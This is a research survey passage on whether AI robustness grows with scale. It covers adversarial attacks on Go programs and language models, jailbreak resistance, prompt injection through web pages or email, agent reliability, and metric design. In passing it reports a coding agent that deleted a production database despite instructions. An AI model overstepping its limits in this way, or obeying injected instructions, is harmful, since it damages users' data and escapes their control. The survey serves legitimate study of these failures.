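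With a low weight on robustness, a CIFAR-10 network trained with TRADES classified 88.6% of pictures correctly when they were clean and 49.1% under a 20-step attack. Mądry and colleagues' network scored 87.3% and 47.0% in the same comparison, so TRADES improved both measures. Raising the weight added 7.5 points under attack but lost 3.7 points of clean accuracy. Ordinary training of the same design reached 95.3% on clean pictures, so even the low-weight network lost substantial clean accuracy, though less than Mądry and colleagues' network did.

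More data and larger networks improved robustness once researchers combined them with adversarial training, as in the 2019 pretraining experiments by Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) cites several other studies in which extra unlabelled images or larger networks made image models more robust. It also cites two that measured how computation affects robustness and concluded that scale alone would not be a full solution.

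On ImageNet, the best robust classifier that Reznik and colleagues tested in 2026 was still about 11 percentage points less accurate on clean images than the best ordinary classifier of 2022.

### Superhuman Go programs

The board game Go is a good test of whether capability alone can produce worst-case reliability. The best programs are far stronger than people, an opponent can only place a stone or pass, and the programs train against copies of themselves that play to win.

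In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program specifically to exploit KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. They used less than 14% of the computation that had been used to train KataGo. The attacker could query KataGo's network but not inspect its weights. It won more than 97% of games against KataGo playing at a superhuman setting.

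The attacker lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. The attacker otherwise plays poorly and loses to amateurs. Human experts have copied the strategy to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

KataGo chooses moves by searching through possible continuations. Letting it search longer helped it resist the attack, but the attacker still won 72% of games when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move, far more than it needs to beat the best human players.

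Tseng, McLean and colleagues then tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). The first came from KataGo's developer, who had already started adding positions from the attack to the program's training games. For the second, the researchers put a version of KataGo through nine rounds in which an attacker looked for a weakness and the defender learned to resist it. For the third, they built a Go program on a transformer instead of KataGo's convolutional network, to see whether the type of network caused the weakness. In the table, search means the number of positions the defending program examined per move.

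| Defending program | Attacker | Search | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, no defence | Original | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, no defence | Original | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo of December 2023, trained on attack positions | New, with a different trick | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo of May 2024, trained on more attack positions | New, with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | From the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
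| KataGo after nine rounds | New | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | New | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer program | Original, retrained | 65,536 | 78% |

Training on a known attack worked well against that attack. After the first defence, KataGo never lost to the original attacker, and after nine rounds it lost only a few percent of games to the attackers it had trained against. But most of the successful new attackers used slight variations on the same ring. People who understand one version find the others no harder, but the programs had to learn them almost separately.

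The defences did make attacks harder. The new attacker in the second-last row easily beat the nine-round version when the defender searched little, but hardly ever won when it searched 4,096 positions. With that much search, the undefended program had lost nearly every game to the original attacker. Even so, training the new attacker took less than 5% of the computation used for the defended program. Finding attacks to train on took 18 times as much computation as the rest of the nine rounds, so Tseng and colleagues suggest that faster ways of finding them might make the approach work.

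These results show that a program can be extremely strong on average and still have a weakness that is easy to exploit. They are weaker evidence on whether robustness grows with skill, because all the programs were already very strong. The programs may also share the weakness because they learned only against copies of themselves. Tseng and colleagues consider this a likely cause now that they have ruled out the type of network.

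### Size and targeted training in language models

Howe and colleagues studied how robustness changes with size in two families of language models, Pythia (up to 12 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (up to 14 billion). Most of the tasks were simple classifications, such as whether an email is spam or whether a film review is positive. The attacks searched for a short string of text that would change the model's answer when added to the input. The researchers included only inputs that the model had classified correctly before the attack, so its ordinary mistakes did not count as a lack of robustness.

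Increasing size alone did not consistently make models harder to attack. On film reviews, the main attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million. Size seemed to make no difference when the task was to judge whether one word is longer than another. Size also mattered less in the Qwen2.5 family.

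Adversarial training had a much larger and more reliable effect. On several tasks, five rounds reduced the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds reduced it to below 5% for models of every size. Accuracy on unaltered text usually stayed the same or improved. The loss of accuracy that image researchers found is therefore not universal, though these classification tasks were mostly easy.

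In this small experiment, the researchers varied model size and safety training separately, which correlations across public models can't do. They found that larger models learned to resist attacks from fewer examples, but needed more computation to reach the same level of robustness. Larger models were also more robust when the attacker put the added text slightly earlier in the input than it had been during training. No model of any size resisted reliably when the attacker put the text at the very beginning.

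Attackers benefit from extra computation too. Suppose a defender spends $D$ on adversarial training, and an attacker must spend $A$ to succeed 2% of the time. The results roughly follow

$$A \propto D^{\,s}$$

where $s$ was below 1 for every model size in the comparison. If $s$ were 0.5, for example, a defender who spent four times as much would only double the attacker's cost. An attacker who also spent four times as much would then succeed more often than before.

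However, larger models took more compute to attack after the same amount of adversarial training. Howe and colleagues think defenders could eventually gain the advantage if model size and adversarial training keep growing together. This extrapolates from models far smaller than today's best and assumes that attackers don't find more efficient methods.

In the same study's one test of harmful requests, which used Qwen2.5 models that already had safety training, larger models were consistently harder to attack. Howe and colleagues attribute this to the safety training, which larger models seem to learn from more efficiently. *Safetywashing* found weak negative correlations between capability and jailbreak resistance, but it compared chat models from many developers, so its results are compatible with a benefit from size within one family.

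*Risk Under Pressure* (2026) measured how much computation an attacker needs to succeed against three sizes of Qwen2.5 chat model, and found that scale helped more against some attacks than others. This measure is useful because two models with the same failure rate under a brief attack may differ greatly in how much computation a determined attacker needs.

A comparison of commercial models also suggests that developers' choices matter a great deal. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models with five kinds of jailbreak. On basic content safety, Meta's Llama models looked safe when asked directly for harmful content, but jailbreaks raised their failure rates severalfold, and in some cases by orders of magnitude. Anthropic's Claude models remained resistant, and some failed less often under attack than without it. The two families differ in general capability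 as well as safety training, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed. It does show that a model's score on direct requests is a poor predictor of its resistance to attack.

### Longer reasoning

A model can also use more computation when it answers, by reasoning for longer. Howe and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI as evidence that this can reliably improve robustness. The Go results partly support this, since more search made every attacker less successful. But the improvement can be slow. Raising KataGo's search from about 4,000 positions to 10 million reduced the original attacker's win rate only from 97% to 72%.

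Letting a model reason for longer is different from training it to reason better. Tong and colleagues compared DeepSeek-V3.2 with DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, a version optimised for long reasoning, and found the specialised version more vulnerable on several measures. They see this as a sign that pursuing reasoning ability reduces safety. One pair of models isn't enough to establish that, and the developer may have put less safety training into the specialised version. But the result resembles AbstentionBench's finding that reasoning training made models less willing to decline unanswerable questions.

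Some abilities also give attackers new opportunities. Howe and colleagues cite research in which a type of jailbreak became more effective as the input grew longer. The ability to read longer documents makes a model more useful, but it also lets attackers use longer jailbreaks.

### Reliability of agents on ordinary tasks

Most agent failures don't involve an attacker. In 2025, for example, an AI coding assistant from Replit deleted a production database despite instructions not to. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites this case and examines whether such unreliability is disappearing as agents improve. The paper tests 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two sets of tasks. GAIA contains 165 general research tasks that require web browsing and handling files. The other set, τ-bench, simulates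 airline customer service, and the paper uses 26 of its tasks whose answers others had checked.

Every model attempted each task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made some tools fail. They designed their measures to be separate from accuracy. For instance, if a model succeeds on task $t$ in a share $p_t$ of its attempts, its consistency over $T$ tasks is

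$$C = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(2p_t - 1)^2$$

Suppose two agents each succeed 60% of the time. One always completes the same six of ten tasks and fails the other four, so its consistency is 1. The other succeeds in three out of five attempts on every task, so its consistency is 0.04. A company could give the first agent the six tasks it can do, but would have to check all of the second agent's work.

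Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months, but overall reliability improved only a little. The gain in reliability was moderate in customer service and barely visible on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that GAIA's open-ended tasks leave more ways to fail.

The different kinds of reliability did not improve together:

- Consistency remained low, and smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so. Larger models may know more ways to do a task, which makes their behaviour vary more between attempts.
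- Most models already coped well with failing tools and altered data formats. Rewording the instructions caused more trouble, especially on GAIA.
- Newer models were better calibrated. Their ability to tell which particular tasks they would fail improved in customer service, but not noticeably on GAIA, where some of the most recent models got worse.
- Newer models broke fewer rules in customer service, and the most capable model from each company did best. Charging or refunding the wrong amount was still the most common violation.

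Developers can train directly for calibration and rule-following, and Rabanser and colleagues suspect that they did, but companies don't publish enough about their training to confirm this. Larger models also tended to do better on calibration, robustness and safety, so scale may have contributed to those gains.

One objection is that a sufficiently capable agent would be reliable anyway, since an agent that succeeds every time is perfectly consistent by definition. The researchers accept this for perfect agents but reply that current ones are far from perfect, and that people keep giving them harder tasks as they improve. This is a good reason to keep measuring reliability separately, but it is less persuasive for a fixed task, such as processing refunds, where continued gains in accuracy might eventually leave few failures.

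The study is also too small to reveal much about very rare failures. Each model made five attempts at each of 26 tasks, or 130 in total. Even if none of them contained a serious violation, the true rate could still be as high as 2.3%, and the real uncertainty is greater because attempts at the same task resemble one another. For comparison, Rabanser and colleagues cite an American aviation target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. They leave safety out of their overall score so that a good average can't hide a rare disaster.

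### What a 50% time horizon leaves out

The best-known measure of progress in AI agents is the time horizon used by METR, an independent evaluation organisation. It is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. METR (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours in November, and that the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

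A model that fails half the time is useful when someone can check the result and try again. To see what the figure might imply about higher reliability, suppose that failures occur at a constant rate throughout a task. If $T_{50}$ is the time horizon, the longest task that a model completes with probability $q$ is

$$T_q = T_{50}\,\frac{\ln(1/q)}{\ln 2}$$

A model with a horizon of 27 hours would complete 99% of tasks that take a person 23 minutes, but it would reach 99.9% only on tasks that take a little over two minutes.

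Older results roughly fit this assumption. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) summarises METR's findings from early 2025, when the best horizon was about an hour. Models then succeeded nearly every time on tasks of under four minutes and less than 10% of the time on tasks of over four hours. The formula gives 95% for a four-minute task and 6% for a four-hour one. But "nearly every time" could mean 95% or 99.9%, and a model with 95% success fails fifty times as often as one with 99.9%.

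If the assumption held, more capable models would be considerably more reliable on tasks of a fixed length. A tenfold longer horizon would cut the failure rate on short tasks to about a tenth, and at the current pace horizons would grow that much in about a year. But Rabanser and colleagues measured slow progress, and Albayaydh and colleagues found across many benchmarks that failures tend to compound in long tasks. Both findings are reasons for doubt. Better general skill may also not remove some causes of failure, such as a misread instruction or a hidden weakness that rarely matters.

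### Injected instructions

Agents are vulnerable to prompt injection, an attack that simpler chatbots largely avoid. An attacker puts instructions in a web page or email, and an agent that reads them may follow them as if they came from its user. The user may not notice, and the agent may have access to the user's files or money.

The Center for AI Safety's newsletter on Prophet Arena reports that agents' vulnerability to attack is largely independent of model scale, so a company can't expect to solve the problem by switching to a larger model. Targeted training is difficult too, and experiments by Howe and colleagues suggest one reason. Their models learned to resist hostile text in one part of the input but not in another, while an agent may encounter it anywhere in what it reads. The reliability study by Rabanser and colleagues deliberately excluded attacks, so an agent could do very well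 on every measure in the study and still obey a malicious email.

### What scale added to targeted work

In experiments that separated the effects of targeted training and model size, targeted training accounted for most of the resistance to attack. The clearest cases are the CIFAR-10 networks and the language models that became far more robust through adversarial training, with no increase in size. Waiting for larger models would not have produced these gains. In Go, targeted training also made programs harder to attack, but new attackers could still beat them.

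Scale helped mostly by making targeted training more effective. This is a step towards the kind of technique Ren and colleagues hoped for in *Safetywashing*, which would make safety improve as models grow. But in the study by Howe and colleagues, adversarial training improved language models of all sizes in proportion, so larger models that started with an advantage kept it but did not extend it. A developer who relies on scale to strengthen a defence still has to repeat the defensive training for each new model, and the attackers' computation grows as well.

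It is harder to tell what has reduced agents' ordinary failures. Better general skill probably explains part of the improvement, especially on short tasks, but the progress in calibration and rule-following may come more from deliberate training. The sceptics' argument that robustness comes with scale is therefore much more plausible for an agent that occasionally mishandles a refund than for one that reads email from strangers, who may try to manipulate it.

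## What a robustness metric that isolates safety would look like

A developer who repeats defensive training on every new model needs a score that distinguishes the effect of that training from an overall gain in capability. Researchers can subtract ordinary errors, keep the model fixed, score something other than accuracy, search for each model's own failures, or compare models of equal capability. Each approach removes some of the influence of capability but can be gamed.

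### Subtracting ordinary errors

Hendrycks and Dietterich built a correction for ordinary accuracy into ImageNet-C. Their relative corruption error counts only the mistakes that a corruption $c$ adds:

$$\text{Relative } CE_c^f = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(E_{s,c}^f - E_{\text{clean}}^f\right)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}} - E_{\text{clean}}^{\text{AlexNet}}\right)}$$

where $E_{s,c}^f$ is model $f$'s error rate at severity $s$ and $E_{\text{clean}}^f$ is its error rate on unaltered pictures.

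With random noise, AlexNet's average error is 88.6%, 45.1 points above its clean error. ResNet-50's is about 70.9%, 47.0 points above its clean error. ResNet-50's raw error is therefore lower, at 80% of AlexNet's, but its relative error (the increase over clean error) is higher, at 104% of AlexNet's. Across all fifteen corruptions, ResNet-50 has a raw score of 76.7 and a relative score of 105.0.

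The relative score also shows improvements that accuracy does not. DenseNet-121 makes more mistakes than ResNet-50 on clean pictures (25.6% against 23.9%), but its relative score is better, at 92.8.

The obvious weakness is that an inaccurate model can have a small gap. AlexNet has the best relative score of the seven networks in the main comparison, although it is the least accurate. A program that guessed at random among the 1,000 categories would be wrong 99.9% of the time with or without corruption, so it would get a perfect score of 0. A developer could also improve the score by making a network worse on clean pictures.

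Dividing corrupted accuracy by clean accuracy is also a reasonable correction, and it gives a different result from subtraction. Averaged over the corruptions, AlexNet's accuracy falls from 56.5% to about 21%, and ResNet-50's from 76.1% to about 39%. ResNet-50 loses slightly more points but keeps 51% of its clean accuracy, compared with AlexNet's 37%. Effective robustness removes the need to choose between subtraction and division, because it uses many ordinary models to estimate the expected drop in accuracy.

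In the formula for differential gain, subtracting the clean error sets the slope $\beta$ at 1, whatever the real trend is. This worked well for the seven networks: the rank correlation between clean accuracy and robustness, calculated from their published results, is 0.93 for the raw score and −0.11 for the relative score. But Hendrycks and Dietterich also tested four newer networks, two DenseNets and two ResNeXts, and adding these raises the correlation for the relative score to 0.69. The larger version of each design lost fewer points to corruption, so building a bigger network could improve even the relative score. Eleven networks are a small sample, but they show why researchers need to recheck such correlations as models change.

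*Safetywashing* cites only one example of later work drifting back towards raw scores, the CLIP paper. That example is mixed, since the paper also reported how far CLIP narrowed the gap between ordinary and shifted accuracy. Other papers from the period differ:

- *Robustness properties of Facebook's ResNeXt WSL models* (2019) reported both the raw and the relative score.
- *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) summarised its results with the average error and the raw score.
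- *Graphs for deep learning representations* (2020) described the relative score as the benchmark's standard measure, and explained that it stops better clean performance from passing as robustness.

The drift was therefore uneven. The benchmark offered both numbers, and authors could choose the more flattering one.

### Keeping the model fixed

Researchers who study the detection of unfamiliar inputs often control for capability by applying every detector to the same classifier. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang et al., 2023) tested 19 detectors on one ResNet-50 with 76.2% accuracy. On unfamiliar images that are hard to detect, AUROC ranged from 49.7%, about chance, to 78.2%, a difference that cannot come from better classification.

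Detectors have improved more on easy unfamiliar pictures than on hard ones. ASH, which alters the network's internal activity before computing a score, did best on both in this comparison, but it beat the top-probability detector from 2016 by 10.5 points on the easy pictures and only 2.2 on the hard ones.

Recent papers still follow this norm. *Anti-coherence Regularized Absolute Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) compares detectors separately on each of ten networks, and its own method has the highest average AUROC on six of them. *Sparsity as a Key* (2026) lists its detector's results on three networks alongside each network's accuracy.

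Holding the network constant still leaves other ways for a detector to gain an advantage. *Backbone-Equated Diffusion OOD via Sparse Internal Snapshots* (Rouzoumka, Pinsolle and colleagues, 2026) studies detectors that use diffusion models, which are trained to remove noise from pictures. Rouzoumka and colleagues point out that a detector can look better because its underlying model happens to suit the test, because it prepares the pictures differently, or because it does more computation on each picture. Their protocol equalises these conditions and counts how many times each detector runs the model. A researcher can also pick the network on which a new detector does best, and Krumpl and colleagues found that the match between network and detector has a large effect.

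Recent results support Ren and colleagues' concern that the fixed-model norm will weaken if a detection score becomes popular. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) compared two very different detectors on 59 combinations of pretrained model and task. Both detectors improved as the pretrained models got better, and the difference between them became negligible. *Evaluating Self-Supervised Learning in Medical Imaging* (2024) likewise attributed higher detection scores to a vision transformer rather than to any of the training methods it compared.

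Anyone who uses the models benefits from these gains, but a public ranking that included them would mostly reward capability. *OpenOOD v1.5* contains a mild example. Its best AUROC on hard pictures, 82.2%, combines ASH with AugMix, a training method that also raised the network's accuracy to 77.6%. The table alone isn't enough to tell how much of the extra 4 points of AUROC came with the higher accuracy.

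### Leaving accuracy out of the score

A fixed model is unnecessary if the score itself excludes accuracy. Calibration is the clearest example. When a model's confidence varies from answer to answer, its Brier score splits into two parts:

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_C\big[(p_C - C)^2\big]}_{\text{calibration error}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_C\big[p_C(1-p_C)\big]}_{\text{refinement}}$$

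Here $C$ is the model's confidence and $p_C$ is the share of answers at that confidence that are correct. The square root of the first part is the root mean square (RMS) calibration error.

Suppose two models each give half their answers with one level of confidence and half with another.

| Model | First half of answers | Second half of answers | Calibration part | Refinement | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
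| Small | 90% confident, 80% right | 60% confident, 40% right | 0.025 | 0.200 | 0.225 |
| Large | 100% confident, 90% right | 90% confident, 70% right | 0.025 | 0.150 | 0.175 |

Both models are overconfident by the same amounts, so their RMS calibration error is the same, about 16 points. The large model has a better Brier score only because it is right more often. Refinement accounts for most of each score and usually shrinks as accuracy rises, so Brier scores follow accuracy closely.

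Ren and colleagues measured how closely calibration scores track accuracy in real models:

| Metric | Chat models | Image classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 95.5% | 98.5% |
| RMS calibration error | 20.1% | 15.2% |

With 26 chat models, the 95% interval around 20.1% is about −20% to 55%, so a moderate correlation is possible. But the difference from the Brier score is far too large to be due to chance. Chat models also had a higher average RMS calibration error than base models, which the metric could show even though it is mostly independent of accuracy.

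A model can get a perfect calibration score with useless confidence estimates. If it is right 60% of the time and reports 60% confidence in every answer, its RMS calibration error is zero, but nobody can tell which answers to check. Another model with the same accuracy could report 100% confidence whenever it is right and 0% whenever it is wrong. It would also be perfectly calibrated, but its refinement would be zero instead of 0.24. Refinement therefore partly measures how well a model recognises its own errors, which matters for safety, and a metric that drops refinement to exclude accuracy no longer measures that ability. A good report would give both the calibration error and a test of whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

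A metric can correlate with accuracy even if its formula doesn't use the correct answers. Along with ImageNet-C, Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced ImageNet-P, which shows a classifier short sequences of gradually changing pictures and counts how often its answer flips. The flip rate doesn't depend on the correct label, but across the same seven networks, the rank correlation between accuracy and stability (a low flip rate) is 0.96. The score is also easy to game, because a network that gave the same answer to every picture would have a perfect flip rate.

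For language models, Ren and colleagues suggest distinguishing between what a model knows and how it tends to behave. ETHICS, which tests whether models recognise moral considerations, had an 82.2% correlation with capability, while the correlation for sycophancy was strongly negative. They warn against relying on this distinction without measuring. The sycophancy score is not independent of capability either, since a strong negative correlation means that a less capable model would usually score better.

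### Searching for each model's own failures

An adaptive attack looks for new weaknesses in every model, but accuracy under attack still includes ordinary mistakes. Dividing it by clean accuracy leaves the share of correct answers that survive the attack:

$$\text{survival rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy under attack}}{\text{accuracy on clean pictures}}$$

In the 2019 pretraining experiments on CIFAR-10, the survival rate rose from 52% to 66%.

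This score depends on how good the attack is, so a defence that only makes good attacks harder to find will look robust until someone tries a better one. Hendrycks and Dietterich give the example of Adversarial Logit Pairing, a defence for large image classifiers that other researchers soon bypassed. It still reduced answer flips by 41% on a version of ImageNet-P with small pictures, although its designers had wanted resistance to attack.

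The rate of rare failures also excludes ordinary mistakes, because it counts only unacceptable outcomes. More capable models may still have fewer such failures, so researchers need to compare this rate between equally capable models as well. A developer can also lower the rate by making a system block more requests. Redwood Research's injury classifier missed very few injuries but rejected about a quarter of harmless text.

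### Comparing models of equal capability

A stricter version of Hendrycks and Mazeika's proposed test compares safety only between equally capable models, which removes the need to estimate a default trend.

Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues apply this idea to fine-tuning, in which a user trains an existing model further for a particular job. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (June 2026), they argue that researchers should first set a capability goal, such as accuracy on that job, and then choose training settings to meet it. Otherwise the settings are arbitrary, and a safety method can look good simply because the model learned less.

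They fine-tuned four models from the Llama and Qwen families and asked each of them 1,840 harmful questions. Another model, Llama Guard, judged the answers. The researchers compared ordinary fine-tuning with SafeLoRA, which afterwards adjusts the changes to the model so that they interfere less with its earlier safety training. These are the results for Llama-8B on school mathematics:

| Version | Accuracy | Harmful answers |
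|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 45.9% | 5.1% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 68.5% | 6.9% |
| SafeLoRA, most accurate version | 67.8% | 3.2% |
| SafeLoRA, safest version | 49.7% | 2.5% |

SafeLoRA more than halved the rate of harmful answers at nearly equal accuracy. The safest version produced only about a dozen fewer harmful answers than the most accurate one, but lost most of what fine-tuning had achieved. A study that reported only this version's safety score would hide that loss.

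The benefit did not appear in every test. On science questions, the most accurate SafeLoRA version of Llama-8B was less accurate than the ordinary one (69.9% against 74.1%) and gave harmful answers more often (6.7% against 3.6%). On mathematics with a smaller Qwen model, SafeLoRA improved both measures. When a method does better or worse on both measures, it has clearly improved or worsened the balance between them, but only for the model and task tested.

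Low capability can also make a safety test unreliable. After fine-tuning on multiple-choice science questions, some models answered harmful questions with a single letter, and Llama Guard classified many of these meaningless answers as unsafe. The measured rate of harmful answers for the smaller Qwen model rose from 27% to 49%. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always measuring whether answers are coherent, because otherwise a judge model may misclassify a lack of capability as a lack of safety.

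Developers can also game this approach by choosing which abilities to match. Two models with equal mathematics scores may differ greatly in their knowledge of chemistry, which matters more for dangerous requests. Matching on several abilities makes this harder, but it leaves fewer models to compare.

### Refusing everything

A model that refuses every request gives no harmful answers. Comparing models with equal accuracy on mathematics may not expose excessive refusal, because a model could solve every equation and still refuse any question that mentions a knife.

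XSTest, one of the four sources of questions in the fine-tuning study, can detect excessive refusal. It contains 200 unsafe requests and 250 safe ones that resemble them. A model that refuses all 450 handles every unsafe request correctly and every safe one incorrectly, so its two success rates average 50%, the same as for a model that refuses nothing. Vishnubhotla and colleagues used only the unsafe half, so their harmfulness scores can't reveal excessive refusal. As with a monitor that labels every record unsafe, the remedy is to include harmless cases and score both kinds.

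A model can also respond safely without refusing, for example by answering a dangerous question with an explanation of the risks and where to get help. In the fine-tuning study, models generally complied more often than they gave harmful answers, and for the smallest Llama model the two rates often moved in opposite directions.

The choice of harmful questions mattered too. After fine-tuning on mathematics, Llama-8B was safer than before on one set of questions and less safe on another. Both results come from the same model, so differences in capability can't explain why they differ. Whoever designs the metric still has to decide which questions best represent the harm they want to prevent.

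### A checklist applied to OpenOOD

The problems with these approaches suggest six questions to ask about any robustness metric. The table applies them to *OpenOOD v1.5*.

| Question | Answer for OpenOOD v1.5 |
|---|---|
| Does it control for capability? | Yes for the 19 detectors that share one ResNet-50, but not for comparisons between different networks |
| Do useless strategies score badly? | Yes, since treating every picture alike gives an AUROC of 50% |
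| Are tuning and computation fair? | Partly. It provides separate pictures for tuning and reports running times, but the detection scores ignore those times |
| Does it look for each model's own weaknesses? | No, every detector faces the same pictures |
| Can researchers recheck its relation to capability? | Yes, because it lists classification accuracy beside most detection scores |
| Do the failures it counts matter in use? | Only partly in the standard test, which leaves out altered pictures of familiar objects |

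The last weakness is serious for a system that works outdoors. A detector can do well on the standard test by flagging anything that looks odd, but it would then also flag a blurred photograph of a dog, even though the photograph still shows a dog. Zhang and colleagues added a version of the test in which the familiar pictures include corrupted photographs, artistic renditions and the newly collected photographs of ImageNetV2. In this version, most detectors lost more than 10 points of AUROC on hard unfamiliar pictures.

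With the network fixed, the top-probability detector fell from 76.0% to 60.8% on these hard pictures. Two newer detectors, GradNorm and SHE, beat it by about 11 points on easy unfamiliar pictures, but by only 1.9 and 0.4 points on the hard ones. Performance on the hard pictures matters more for a driverless car that must notice an unfamiliar kind of vehicle in fog.
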